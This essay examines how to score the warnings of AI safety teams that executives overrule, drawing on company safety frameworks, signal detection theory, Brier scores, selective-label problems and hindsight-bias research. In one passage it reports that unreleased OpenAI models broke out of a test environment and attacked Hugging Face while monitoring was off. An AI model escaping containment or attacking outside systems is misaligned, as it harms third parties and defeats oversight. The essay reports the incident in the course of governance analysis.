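# Assigning credit and blame to AI safety teams whose warnings went unheeded

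## Who warns inside an AI company, and who can overrule them?

Companies that build large AI models employ assessors who work before and after release to find and report ways a system, or somebody using it, could do serious harm. Most assessors cannot stop anything themselves. They warn a decision-maker, usually an executive, who then acts on the warning or overrules it. A warning here means a statement, made before the event, that a harm is likely enough to justify a different decision. Governments have argued for decades about how to judge their intelligence analysts, who are in the same position.

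Suppose that four days before a company plans to release a model, a biologist on the testing staff reports that it can correct mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and asks for a month's delay to fix this. The chief executive reads the report, thinks the risk is small and releases the model on schedule. A year passes and nobody hears of an attack. That doesn't settle whether the biologist was wrong. If the biologist thought there was a one in twenty chance of an attack, a quiet year was always the most likely result. And if the chief executive had agreed to the delay, the year would probably have been just as quiet, and colleagues might now think the month was wasted.

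### The people who warn

Members of a red team attack a model as a hostile user would, for instance by trying to talk it out of its refusals. They usually report a demonstration that a particular trick produced a particular answer.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities measure how much the model could help someone who had already got past its refusals. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling the most serious risks, they test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may find better methods after release. If the tests find no dangerous capability, that shows only that the testers did not elicit one with the tools they had.

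Misuse investigators work mostly after a model is released. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists automated classifiers, rules, content review and manual analysis among the ways it detects misuse. An investigator's warning often concerns a person rather than a model, and the company may then have to decide whether to close an account or call the police.

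Warnings can also come from outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Outside evaluators depend on the company for access, though not for promotion.

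It isn't always clear which team a record belongs to. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said that the leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Judging "the safety team" at OpenAI therefore requires knowing which lead saw which evidence.

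### What a warning contains

A warning can hold three things, and people often praise or condemn all of them at once.

The biologist might find that the model corrected the dangerous procedure in 14 of 20 attempts. Another tester can check this by repeating the attempts, so nobody has to wait for an attack to learn whether the finding is sound, and a year without an attack wouldn't refute it.

The probability of harm is harder to check. A forecast of "a 5% chance of an attack within a year" is compatible with either outcome, so one case provides very little evidence about whether 5% was right. Checking that takes a run of comparable forecasts.

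The recommended action depends on costs as well as odds. Suppose the month's delay would cost $20 million and remove the danger entirely, and an attack would do $1 billion of damage. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%, since 2% of $1 billion is $20 million. At the biologist's estimate of 5%, the expected damage is $50 million, so delay is the better choice. A chief executive who disagrees about the probability and puts it at 1% expects $10 million of damage and releases. But the chief executive might accept the 5% and still refuse to delay, by valuing the possible damage at $300 million, which makes the expected loss $15 million. They would then disagree about how to value the damage, and the biologist has no special authority on that question.

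An assessor can judge a model correctly but be wrong about whether to delay its release. An executive can fully accept the assessor's finding and still make a bad decision.

Real assessments don't neatly separate findings from judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which its policy required a special case about misaligned goals. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than the company would like.

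### From warning to decision

As of late 2026, a test score alone does not stop a release at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Someone senior first has to accept what the score means. The companies differ in who that is and in how much they have published about who can overturn that judgment.

OpenAI has published the most detailed description of the path a warning takes. Before a release, staff run automated tests with thresholds set in advance and put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, or asks for deeper work such as laboratory studies. For a model at the level called High, the group also reads a Safeguards Report and judges whether the protections reduce the risk enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more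 testing, or find the protections insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release.

All of this is advice, and the chief executive or their designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and it may decide without the group. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

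The rules require a model at the High level to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, likewise rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it leaves the question of who decides to the older document, which gives the chief executive the last word on whether a risk is acceptable. In practice, a bad test result starts a procedure, and it blocks a release only if the decision-maker agrees with the assessors about what the result means or if the board steps in.

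A finding can still halt work on a model. OpenAI committed to halting development of models at the highest level, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it paused work on its Astra model after concluding that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and set out stronger safeguards for release.

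These rules are changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate controls for research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that the company aspires to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is low enough.

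The formal path also covers only large-scale harm. The Preparedness Framework is for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer governance framework starts lower, at risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. An investigator's concern about one violent user falls well below both thresholds, and these two documents don't settle who should hear it.

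Anthropic has moved away from rules that require an automatic pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even where the policy doesn't require it. That freedom is much less useful to an assessor than a duty to pause, because an executive who hears a warning and carries on where no duty applies has broken no rule.

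Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company makes its own determinations about its models, and the clearest outside check is on the evidence behind them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It also approves the reviewers Anthropic selects and receives regular briefings. Anthropic's public log of changes lists no official who signs off on a release and no power for the Trust to reverse one. On that evidence, if the Trust objected to a Risk Report, it could get a second opinion and argue its case to the board.

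OpenAI and Anthropic let employees report suspected breaches of their policies. This helps an assessor when somebody skips a required test, but much less when an executive follows the procedure, reads the test results and disagrees with the safety team.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also works from levels of dangerous capability. According to a summary by the website ConductAtlas, once a model reaches a critical level, the developers must prepare safeguards and write a safety case, which "an appropriate corporate governance body" must approve before general release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had extended these reviews to large internal rollouts. This rule offers some protection, because the body can hold a model back by withholding approval. But the body is part of the company, and the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework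 v3.1* called the new section on governance thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. An assessor who is overruled at Google DeepMind seems to have few other places to take a warning.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

Judging an assessor's decisions requires comparing what the assessor did with what would have happened if the company had carried on as planned.

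| | Harm would have followed | No harm would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| **The assessor warned** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The assessor did not warn** | Miss | Correct silence |

All four boxes matter, because an assessor can avoid every miss by objecting to all releases, or avoid every false alarm by never objecting, and neither approach helps a decision-maker. People forget the box for correct silence because nobody writes a news story about a model that testers passed and that then hurt no one.

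The table covers the assessor's call but not what the decision-maker did with it, which makes it hard to fill in from outside the company. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that monitoring had not been running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. If no assessor saw the danger, this was a miss. But if an assessor asked for monitoring and a manager overruled the request because he or she judged the model too weak to need it, the assessor scored a hit. Pachocki's explanation, as Constantin reports it, is consistent with both possibilities.

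### Three situations in which the record is hard to read

**The decision-maker overrules the warning.** OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model despite the unease of some testers. Since the company goes ahead as planned, people can at least see what happens, although one uneventful release is weak evidence against a warning of a 5% risk, and some misuse never comes to light. Outsiders usually don't know what the assessor found, what odds the assessor gave, or what the executive answered. OpenAI promises to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees may request a summary of the group's recommendation. It promises the public the test results and its own reasons for deploying, but not the group's recommendation, so a reader of the published material may never learn that there was a warning to overrule.

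When the decision-maker acts on a warning and nothing visible happens, even a well-documented exchange won't show whether the warning was right, because no one observed what would have happened without the delay or the extra safeguard. A self-negating warning, one that prevents the harm it predicts, therefore looks the same afterward as a false alarm. The expense of acting is easy to see. OpenAI's new monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power, which will show up in budgets whether or not the monitoring ever prevents anything.

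After a disaster, people find and share the memo that warned of it, but without the rest of the file. A team that sends 200 warnings a year will have one that fits almost any disaster. Judging what that warning was worth when it arrived requires the other 199 and the evidence the decision-maker had at the time. Both need to come from documents written before the harm, because the people involved will now remember the danger as more obvious than it was.

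## How can a record of warnings be scored?

Scoring a team's hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences requires separating its discrimination from its threshold, which people usually conflate. Discrimination is the team's ability to tell dangerous releases from safe ones, and the threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the team warns.

The standard tool for scoring a record of warnings is signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime efforts to spot aircraft on radar. Medical researchers now use it to assess radiologists and diagnostic tests. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) proposed scoring intelligence analysts the same way.

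### Two teams and 200 releases

Suppose a company plans 200 releases, ten of which would cause serious harm if they went ahead unchanged. Suppose also that we know which ten, though in reality nobody could. Two teams assess all 200. Team A warns 40 times and catches eight of the harmful releases. Team B warns 12 times and catches five.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 40 | 12 |
| Hits, out of 10 harmful releases | 8 | 5 |
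| False alarms, out of 190 harmless releases | 32 | 7 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 4% |
| d′ | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| Right calls, out of all 200 | 83% | 94% |

The hit rate is the share of harmful releases that drew a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that did. A company that has just suffered a disaster would probably prefer Team A. One that has just sat through a month's pointless delay would prefer Team B. Yet the two teams are equally good at telling dangerous releases from safe ones, which shows up in a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

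d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. 80% of the curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so z(80%) is 0.84. The z of 50% is zero, and smaller percentages have a negative z. d′ is therefore 0.84 − (−0.96) = 1.80 for Team A and 0 − (−1.79) = 1.79 for Team B.

To see why this measures skill, imagine that each team boils its evidence about a release down to one number. Harmless releases mostly get low numbers and harmful ones high numbers, but luck and imperfect tests spread both groups into overlapping bell curves. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The team then picks a threshold and warns about everything above it. Team B has put its threshold almost exactly at the average harmful release, so it misses half of them. Team A's is about 0.8 standard deviations lower, which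 catches three more harmful releases and sweeps in 25 more harmless ones. Moving the threshold changes both rates and leaves d′ alone. A team that was only guessing would have equal rates and a d′ of zero. (The formula assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which real evidence may not be.)

Counting how often each team was right is a poor way to score them. Team B wins easily on that count, but a team that never warned about anything would beat them both, with 95%. McClelland avoids the percentage of correct calls because it depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the harm is among all the cases. He gives the example of a company where 2% of employees use drugs. Its test catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else. Out of 1,000 employees, 68 test positive, but only 19 of them are users, because there are so many more non-users. Similarly, if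 very few releases would cause serious harm, most warnings from even an excellent safety team will be false alarms.

### What a false alarm costs

Since the teams are equally skilled, the choice between them comes down to money and lives. A decision-maker who wants to minimise expected losses should act on a warning when

p > C / L

where p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid. The biologist's month of delay, at $20 million against a $1 billion attack, had a threshold of 2%. If the delay would remove only half the danger, L drops to $500 million and the threshold rises to 4%.

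The company can use the same figures to decide which team to prefer, assuming that managers act on every warning and that acting always prevents the harm. Team A's 40 warnings cost $800 million and its two misses cost $2 billion, for a total of $2.8 billion. Team B's warnings cost $240 million, but its five misses bring the total to $5.24 billion, so Team A is the better choice. If each delay cost $200 million instead, Team A would cost $10 billion and Team B $7.4 billion. The totals are equal when C is about 11% of L, because Team A issues 28 more warnings than Team B and prevents three more harms.

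So a team can have the wrong warning threshold for its company without being bad at its job. It can't work out the right one from test results, because somebody has to put a value on the harm. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers, two psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that analysts should supply the probabilities and elected officials should decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Officials who can't tolerate even a 1% chance of a miss may defend that view in public, but they shouldn't press analysts to raise their estimates. Similarly, an executive at an AI company may openly tell the safety team to warn less often, but shouldn't ask it to lower its estimate of the danger.

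### Accountability ping-pong

Tetlock and Mellers were mostly worried about what happens when critics judge an agency by its latest mistake. After a miss, critics ask why nobody saw it coming, and analysts start to warn on weaker evidence, which produces false alarms. The agency gets a reputation for crying wolf, so its analysts raise the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". Everyone involved may think they are fixing the agency, but its discrimination stays the same. Executives who press Team B to change after a disaster may just turn it into Team A, and after 32 false alarms they may press it to become Team B again.

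Blaming analysts for misses and then for false alarms also gives them a reason to write forecasts that nobody can check, since critics can attack a clear record more easily. Tetlock and Mellers instead want analysts to get better at telling real threats from false ones, which would bring more hits and fewer false alarms at once. They admit that nobody knows how much analysts can improve.

McClelland suspects something similar happened in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark didn't treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk false alarms. Two incidents can't establish that, but experiments show that people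 move their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change.

American tornado warnings are much better evidence. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers 31 years of them. Between 1986 and the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about rose from about a quarter to nearly 70%, while the share of warnings that proved false slowly fell. Changing the threshold for issuing a warning wouldn't normally improve both, so the forecasters had probably become better at telling which storms were dangerous.

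In 2012 the weather service shortened its standard warning and apparently put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. False alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes with advance warning, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–16. Brooks and Correia calculated that differences in the tornadoes' strength explained less than a tenth of that drop. They interpret the episode as a change in the threshold for issuing warnings.

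Either of the National Weather Service's official targets for tornado warnings would be misleading on its own. The service aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, measured over the minutes each one lasts, and for no more than 71% of its warnings to be false. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found that it had met the false-alarm target in nine of 12 years and consistently missed the detection target. Team A would meet the detection target but miss the false-alarm target, since 80% of its warnings are false, and Team B would do the reverse.

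### When managers act on the warnings

Weather forecasters' warnings are easier to score than those of AI safety teams. A tornado warning may lead people to take shelter, but it doesn't stop the tornado, so everyone can see later whether the forecast was right.

If the company's managers act on 20 of Team A's 40 warnings and prevent six of the eight harms, only two warnings will appear to have come true, although eight were right. The team's apparent success rate falls from 20% to 5% because managers acted on its warnings.

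This also distorts d′. Four harms still happen, two that Team A warned about and two that it missed, so its hit rate looks like 50%. It also appears to have raised 38 false alarms over 196 harmless releases, and d′ comes out at about 0.9, half the true figure. Excluding the 20 releases where managers stepped in raises d′ only to about 1.3. The warnings the managers acted on were right more often than the others, so the others make the team look worse than it is. If the managers had chosen 20 warnings at random, about four of the other 20 would have come true, and the success rate would still have been one in five.

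*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. Its main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant, and judges don't release people at random. Anyone testing a prediction of who will skip a hearing therefore has outcomes only for a skewed sample, the defendants whom judges chose to release.

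An AI company's decision may change the outcome as well as hide it, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats as a separate source of error. A cancelled release leaves an obvious gap in the record, but a year without incidents after a release with an added safeguard looks like a real result, even though the safeguard may have prevented the harm. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) counted such self-defeating predictions among the natural barriers to learning from an intelligence agency's record.

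Statistical methods can't recover the missing outcomes without added assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the case where a decision-maker knew things that never went into the records. The data may then support only a range of answers. For Team A, anywhere from two to 22 of the 40 warnings could have been right, because two visibly came true, 18 visibly didn't, and nobody knows about the 20 that managers acted on. To get a single figure, a scorer has to assume that, among releases with similar evidence on file, the managers' choices were unrelated to which releases were really dangerous, and few executives would want to say that about their own decisions.

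Researchers studying courts have a partial remedy, which is to use the differences between lenient and strict judges, but this is little help where one chief executive makes every final decision. Another partial remedy is to use expert judgment, as in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological patients. Where treatment has hidden whether a patient would have recovered, experts judge what would have happened, and the researchers score those cases separately from cases with known outcomes. An AI company could ask outside specialists to do the same for releases it delayed. Their verdicts would still be guesses about harm that never happened, and they should go into the record before anyone averages them with real outcomes.

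### Warnings that nobody can score

All of this assumes that the team's prediction was clear. The warning "This model could help someone build a biological weapon" is true whether the chance is one in 10,000 or 60%. No event would refute it, and it gives no date by which anything should have happened.

American intelligence agencies have long made forecasts in vague language. McClelland searched unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' formal joint assessments, from several recent years. Each opened with a page explaining a set of approved words, from "remote" to "almost certainly", but the estimates rarely used those words and relied much more on ones like "could". Tetlock and Mellers point out that readers can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten. They recommend the clairvoyance test, which requires a forecast to be clear enough that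 a clairvoyant could answer yes or no without asking what it meant.

The biologist's warning would pass if it read: "If the company releases this model on 1 June without the fix, there is a 5% chance that within a year a government will publicly link it to a biological attack that injures at least ten people." This version has a probability, an event and a date. It could still be a poor measure of the danger, since a government might never discover the link, but two people who disagreed about the biologist would at least agree on whether the event had happened.

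Scorers commonly grade forecasts like this with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

The score is the average squared difference between each forecast's stated probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

After a year without an attack, the biologist's 5% scores 0.0025 and the chief executive's 1% scores 0.0001. The chief executive's score is better, but it would be better after any such year, even if the true probability of an attack was 5%. Over 100 similar releases with five attacks, the biologist would do better, averaging 0.0475 against 0.0491. That gap is very small, even though the threshold for delay was 2% and the two would have made opposite decisions all 100 times. When harms are rare, forecasters can get nearly the same score while favoring very different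 actions.

An advantage of the Brier score is that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the biologist privately thought 5% but wrote 30% to get the chief executive's attention, the expected score would worsen from 0.0475 to 0.11. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) records a common defence of this kind of exaggeration, "I made the right mistake", on the grounds that underestimating an enemy is so much worse than overestimating one. The cost-loss rule already accounts for the harm of a miss through L. If a miss would be terrible, L is large and a 5% chance is enough to justify acting, so raising p as well counts that harm twice.

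Scorers also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. Calibration matters because the cost-loss rule leads to bad decisions if the probabilities are wrong. But good calibration doesn't require much skill. Somebody who answered "5%" for all 200 releases would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the ten harmful ones.

Any of these scores can also go up without the team improving. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could inflate an accuracy score by adding easy questions. If Team B also assessed 800 trivial updates and correctly stayed silent about all of them, its false-alarm rate would fall below 1% and its d′ would rise from 1.8 to about 2.5. The scorer therefore has to settle the list of cases before anyone knows the results.

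### How accurate are professional forecasters?

Intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts, but one Canadian unit kept records that made scoring possible. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had given their forecasts numerical probabilities, using nine values from 0 to 10 out of 10. Two outside experts then worked out what had happened.

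The analysts did very well. If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", 94% of their forecasts were right. The area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate was 0.940, which means there was about a 94% chance that they had given a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Senior analysts scored 0.951 on this measure, and junior analysts scored 0.909.

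Their average Brier score was 0.074, which looks worse than the 0.0475 that a know-nothing would earn by answering "5%" for all 200 releases. The comparison is unfair, because events that happen about half the time are much harder to score well on than rare ones. Mandel and Barnes split the score into parts to deal with this:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

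The variance depends only on how often the events happened, and it equals the score of someone who knew only that frequency. The analysts' discrimination removed 76% of the variance, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts.

Most of the remaining calibration error was underconfidence. Events the analysts thought likely tended to happen more often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely tended to happen less often. They were more underconfident in forecasts that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes found that a table of corrections, such as changing every 75% to 90%, would have cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They advise other organisations not to copy the table without first studying their own forecasts.

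In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied that the questions may have been easy. Of the forecasts, 96% were for less than a year ahead, and more than half earned a nearly perfect score. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only after they knew the answers, so hindsight could have affected their ratings. The Brier score also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, so an analyst whose only error was about a world war could still rank first.

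Neither side discusses the fact that the Canadian study also left out the kind of forecast safety teams usually make. Mandel and Barnes scored only unconditional forecasts, such as whether a country would start a war within six months, and set aside the 15% of judgments that took the form "if X happens, Y is likely". A safety team's warning nearly always takes that form, because it is about what will happen if the company goes ahead. The Canadian scale also had nothing between zero and 10%, the range in which the biologist and the chief executive disagreed, so the study doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 5% one. It is still good evidence that professionals can forecast well when managers question their reasoning, and that a scorer can show this from ordinary working papers.

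Many forecasts were hard to score, even in a unit that asked for numbers. About 16% of the unconditional ones had no number because their wording was too loose, and about 20% of those with numbers were too vague for the experts to tell clearly whether they had come true. When Mandel and Barnes added each group back in with cautious assumptions, the Brier score rose only to 0.097 at worst.

### Too few disasters, and no two alike

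Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that it applies to AI, because serious harms from AI models are rare and a biological attack has little in common with a break-in by an autonomous agent. Intelligence officials have made the same objection about events like the collapse of the Soviet Union. Tetlock and Mellers dismiss the officials' other excuses for avoiding numbers but agree that this one has some force, because a 10% forecast isn't proved wrong when the event happens.

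The arithmetic supports the sceptics on disasters. A run of 20 releases without an attack would be only 2.3 times as likely under the chief executive's 1% estimate as under the biologist's 5%. Raising that ratio to 12 would take about 60 such releases, and by then the models would have changed greatly. Even with the invented record of 200 releases, a single outcome can noticeably change a team's score. If one of Team B's false alarms had been a hit, its d′ would have been 2.1 instead of 1.8.

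The usual reply is to score smaller predictions, which come true or fail much more often. This can work even when the events don't repeat. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 geopolitical events over two years. Some forecasters were better than others, and their skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

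A safety team could do something similar every week. Before running a test, the biologist could predict how many of 20 attempts the model will correct. A red team could state the chance that outsiders will publish a way around the model's refusals within 30 days of release. A misuse investigator could predict how many of this month's suspicious accounts a second investigator will also judge dangerous. Test results also partly avoid the selective labels problem, because a company that delays a release can keep a copy of the unfixed model and run the test on it.

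How much such a record supports a warning about a catastrophe depends on which estimates went into the warning. The biologist's 5% combines the chance that somebody will attempt an attack, the chance that the model will make a real difference and the chance that the attack will succeed. Years of accurate predictions about laboratory tests would be a good reason to trust the biologist on what the model can do, but very little reason to trust the biologist on how many people want to use it for an attack. A police or intelligence analyst with a record of their own may be the better guide on that question.

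## How much credit does a warning earn by coming true?

Suppose the chief executive overrules the biologist and releases the model on 1 June without the fix. The following March, a government announces that somebody used the model to prepare a biological attack that injured 30 people. The biologist's memo soon reaches the newspapers, and most readers conclude that the biologist is an excellent judge of risk and that the chief executive was reckless. The attack supports both conclusions, but less strongly than most people would think.

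### Did the warning match the attack?

To count as a hit, the biologist's warning should have described the harm that occurred, identified its cause, and given a period in which it did occur. It should also have recommended something the chief executive could still do when the warning arrived.

The biologist forecast an attack that would injure at least ten people within a year, so the harm and the period match what happened. The cause matches too if the model corrected a faulty laboratory procedure for the attacker, but that needs more investigation. A month's delay to make a specific fix is a usable recommendation, unlike "take biology more seriously". Four days' notice is short but enough to postpone a release.

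A warning can be useless and still be a good forecast. If the biologist had sent the memo an hour before the release, to an executive on a plane, the attack would still be evidence that the biologist understood the model, but it wouldn't be much evidence against the executive.

Suppose investigators find that the attacker already had a working procedure and used the model only to write emails that tricked a laboratory into sending a sample. Then the biologist was right for the wrong reason. The model did help with an attack within the year, but the attacker didn't need the help that the biologist wanted to remove. A good check is whether the recommended action would have prevented the harm for the reason the assessor gave. A month's delay might have disrupted the attacker's plans by chance, but that wouldn't show any insight on the biologist's part.

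A warning that comes true later than forecast deserves more credit. Suppose the attack came 14 months after the release, through exactly the procedure that worried the biologist. The one-year forecast would have failed. But if the risk was really 5% a year for as long as the unfixed model stayed available, the first attack had a 5% chance of coming in the first year and a 4.75% chance (95% × 5%) of coming in the second. An observer should therefore think almost as well of the biologist's understanding in either case.

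Anyone with a failed forecast can claim to have been early. A biologist whose memo predicted an attack too soon has a better claim if the memo set out the steps that would lead to the attack and investigators later found that those steps happened. If an assessor still believes a warning after its date has passed, they should reissue it with a new date, and a scorer should count every version, including the ones that failed.

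### What a single hit shows

Suppose the warning passes all these tests. Suppose also that a skilled assessor warns before 80% of harms and an unskilled one before 40%, and that an observer initially thinks the biologist is equally likely to be either. After the attack, the chance that the biologist is skilled is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

One hit should raise the observer's confidence that the biologist is skilled from 50% to 67%. If the observer thought beforehand that only one assessor in ten was skilled, the hit raises it from 10% to only 18%. Starting from 50%, four hits in a row would raise it to 94%, but that would take four biological attacks.

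An assessor who warns about every release would have scored this hit and every other one. If the observer initially thought the biologist was equally likely to be skilled, unskilled or someone who always warns, the hit makes "always warns" the most likely at 45%, followed by "skilled" at 36% and "unskilled" at 18%. Following someone who always warns would cost $4 billion, from 200 delays at $20 million each, compared with $2.8 billion for following Team A.

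The observer can rule this out by finding one release that the biologist cleared. If a skilled assessor stays silent about 83% of harmless releases, as Team A did, and an unskilled one about 60%, then after the hit and one correct silence there is a 73% chance that the biologist is skilled. A hit is little evidence that an assessor can tell harmful releases from harmless ones until someone also checks the harmless ones.

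It also isn't surprising that somebody warned. If ten unskilled assessors each independently warn before 40% of harms, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them warned about any given harm. A journalist who looks for someone whose warning was ignored will therefore nearly always find one.

An attack was five times as likely under the biologist's estimate of 5% as under the chief executive's 1%, so an observer who had trusted the two estimates equally should now put 83% on the biologist's, up from 50%. That is a big change from one event. But the same reasoning would favor a colleague who had said 50% over the biologist by a factor of ten, and that colleague may say 50% about everything.

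### Why a hit seems to show more

Once people know what happened, they tend to overstate how foreseeable it was, which is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes the classic experiments, in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others read a version with an extra sentence reporting one of the outcomes as true. In most of these versions, the reported outcome was false.

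In one group, students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while students who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Students who read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among students given no ending. After a biological attack, the biologist's finding that the model corrected the procedure in 14 of 20 attempts will probably look like the most important fact in the file, and the chief executive's reasons for doubting it will look like excuses.

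Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known, the rise was 8.7 points. He also describes a study in which people made predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to remember what they had predicted. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The biologist may therefore sincerely remember a 5% warning as a much stronger one.

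Hindsight bias can be unfair to both the chief executive and the biologist. It makes the danger seem obvious in retrospect, so the chief executive looks more reckless, and the biologist can look less perceptive because it seems that anyone could have seen it.

People can still learn from outcomes. In Fischhoff's example, a judge has seen four practically identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas also win a fifth, the judge may reasonably raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50%. An attack is likewise a good reason to raise the estimated risk of the next release, but it doesn't change what the chief executive could have known on 1 June. Drawing on a history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Fischhoff thought it unfair to blame people for occasional surprises when information is poor, unless the critics admit that it is poor and try to improve the system.

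Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the one in which people try to ignore the outcome with 890 participants and found a substantial difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failure from 2024, but its topic and reported result are so similar to those of Seda and colleagues that it may be the same experiment. FORRT also records that Chen and colleagues reproduced a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people. The bias is probably real, given how many other studies have found it, but its size seems to vary a lot, so subtracting 10.8 points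 from a critic's estimate would not reliably correct for it.

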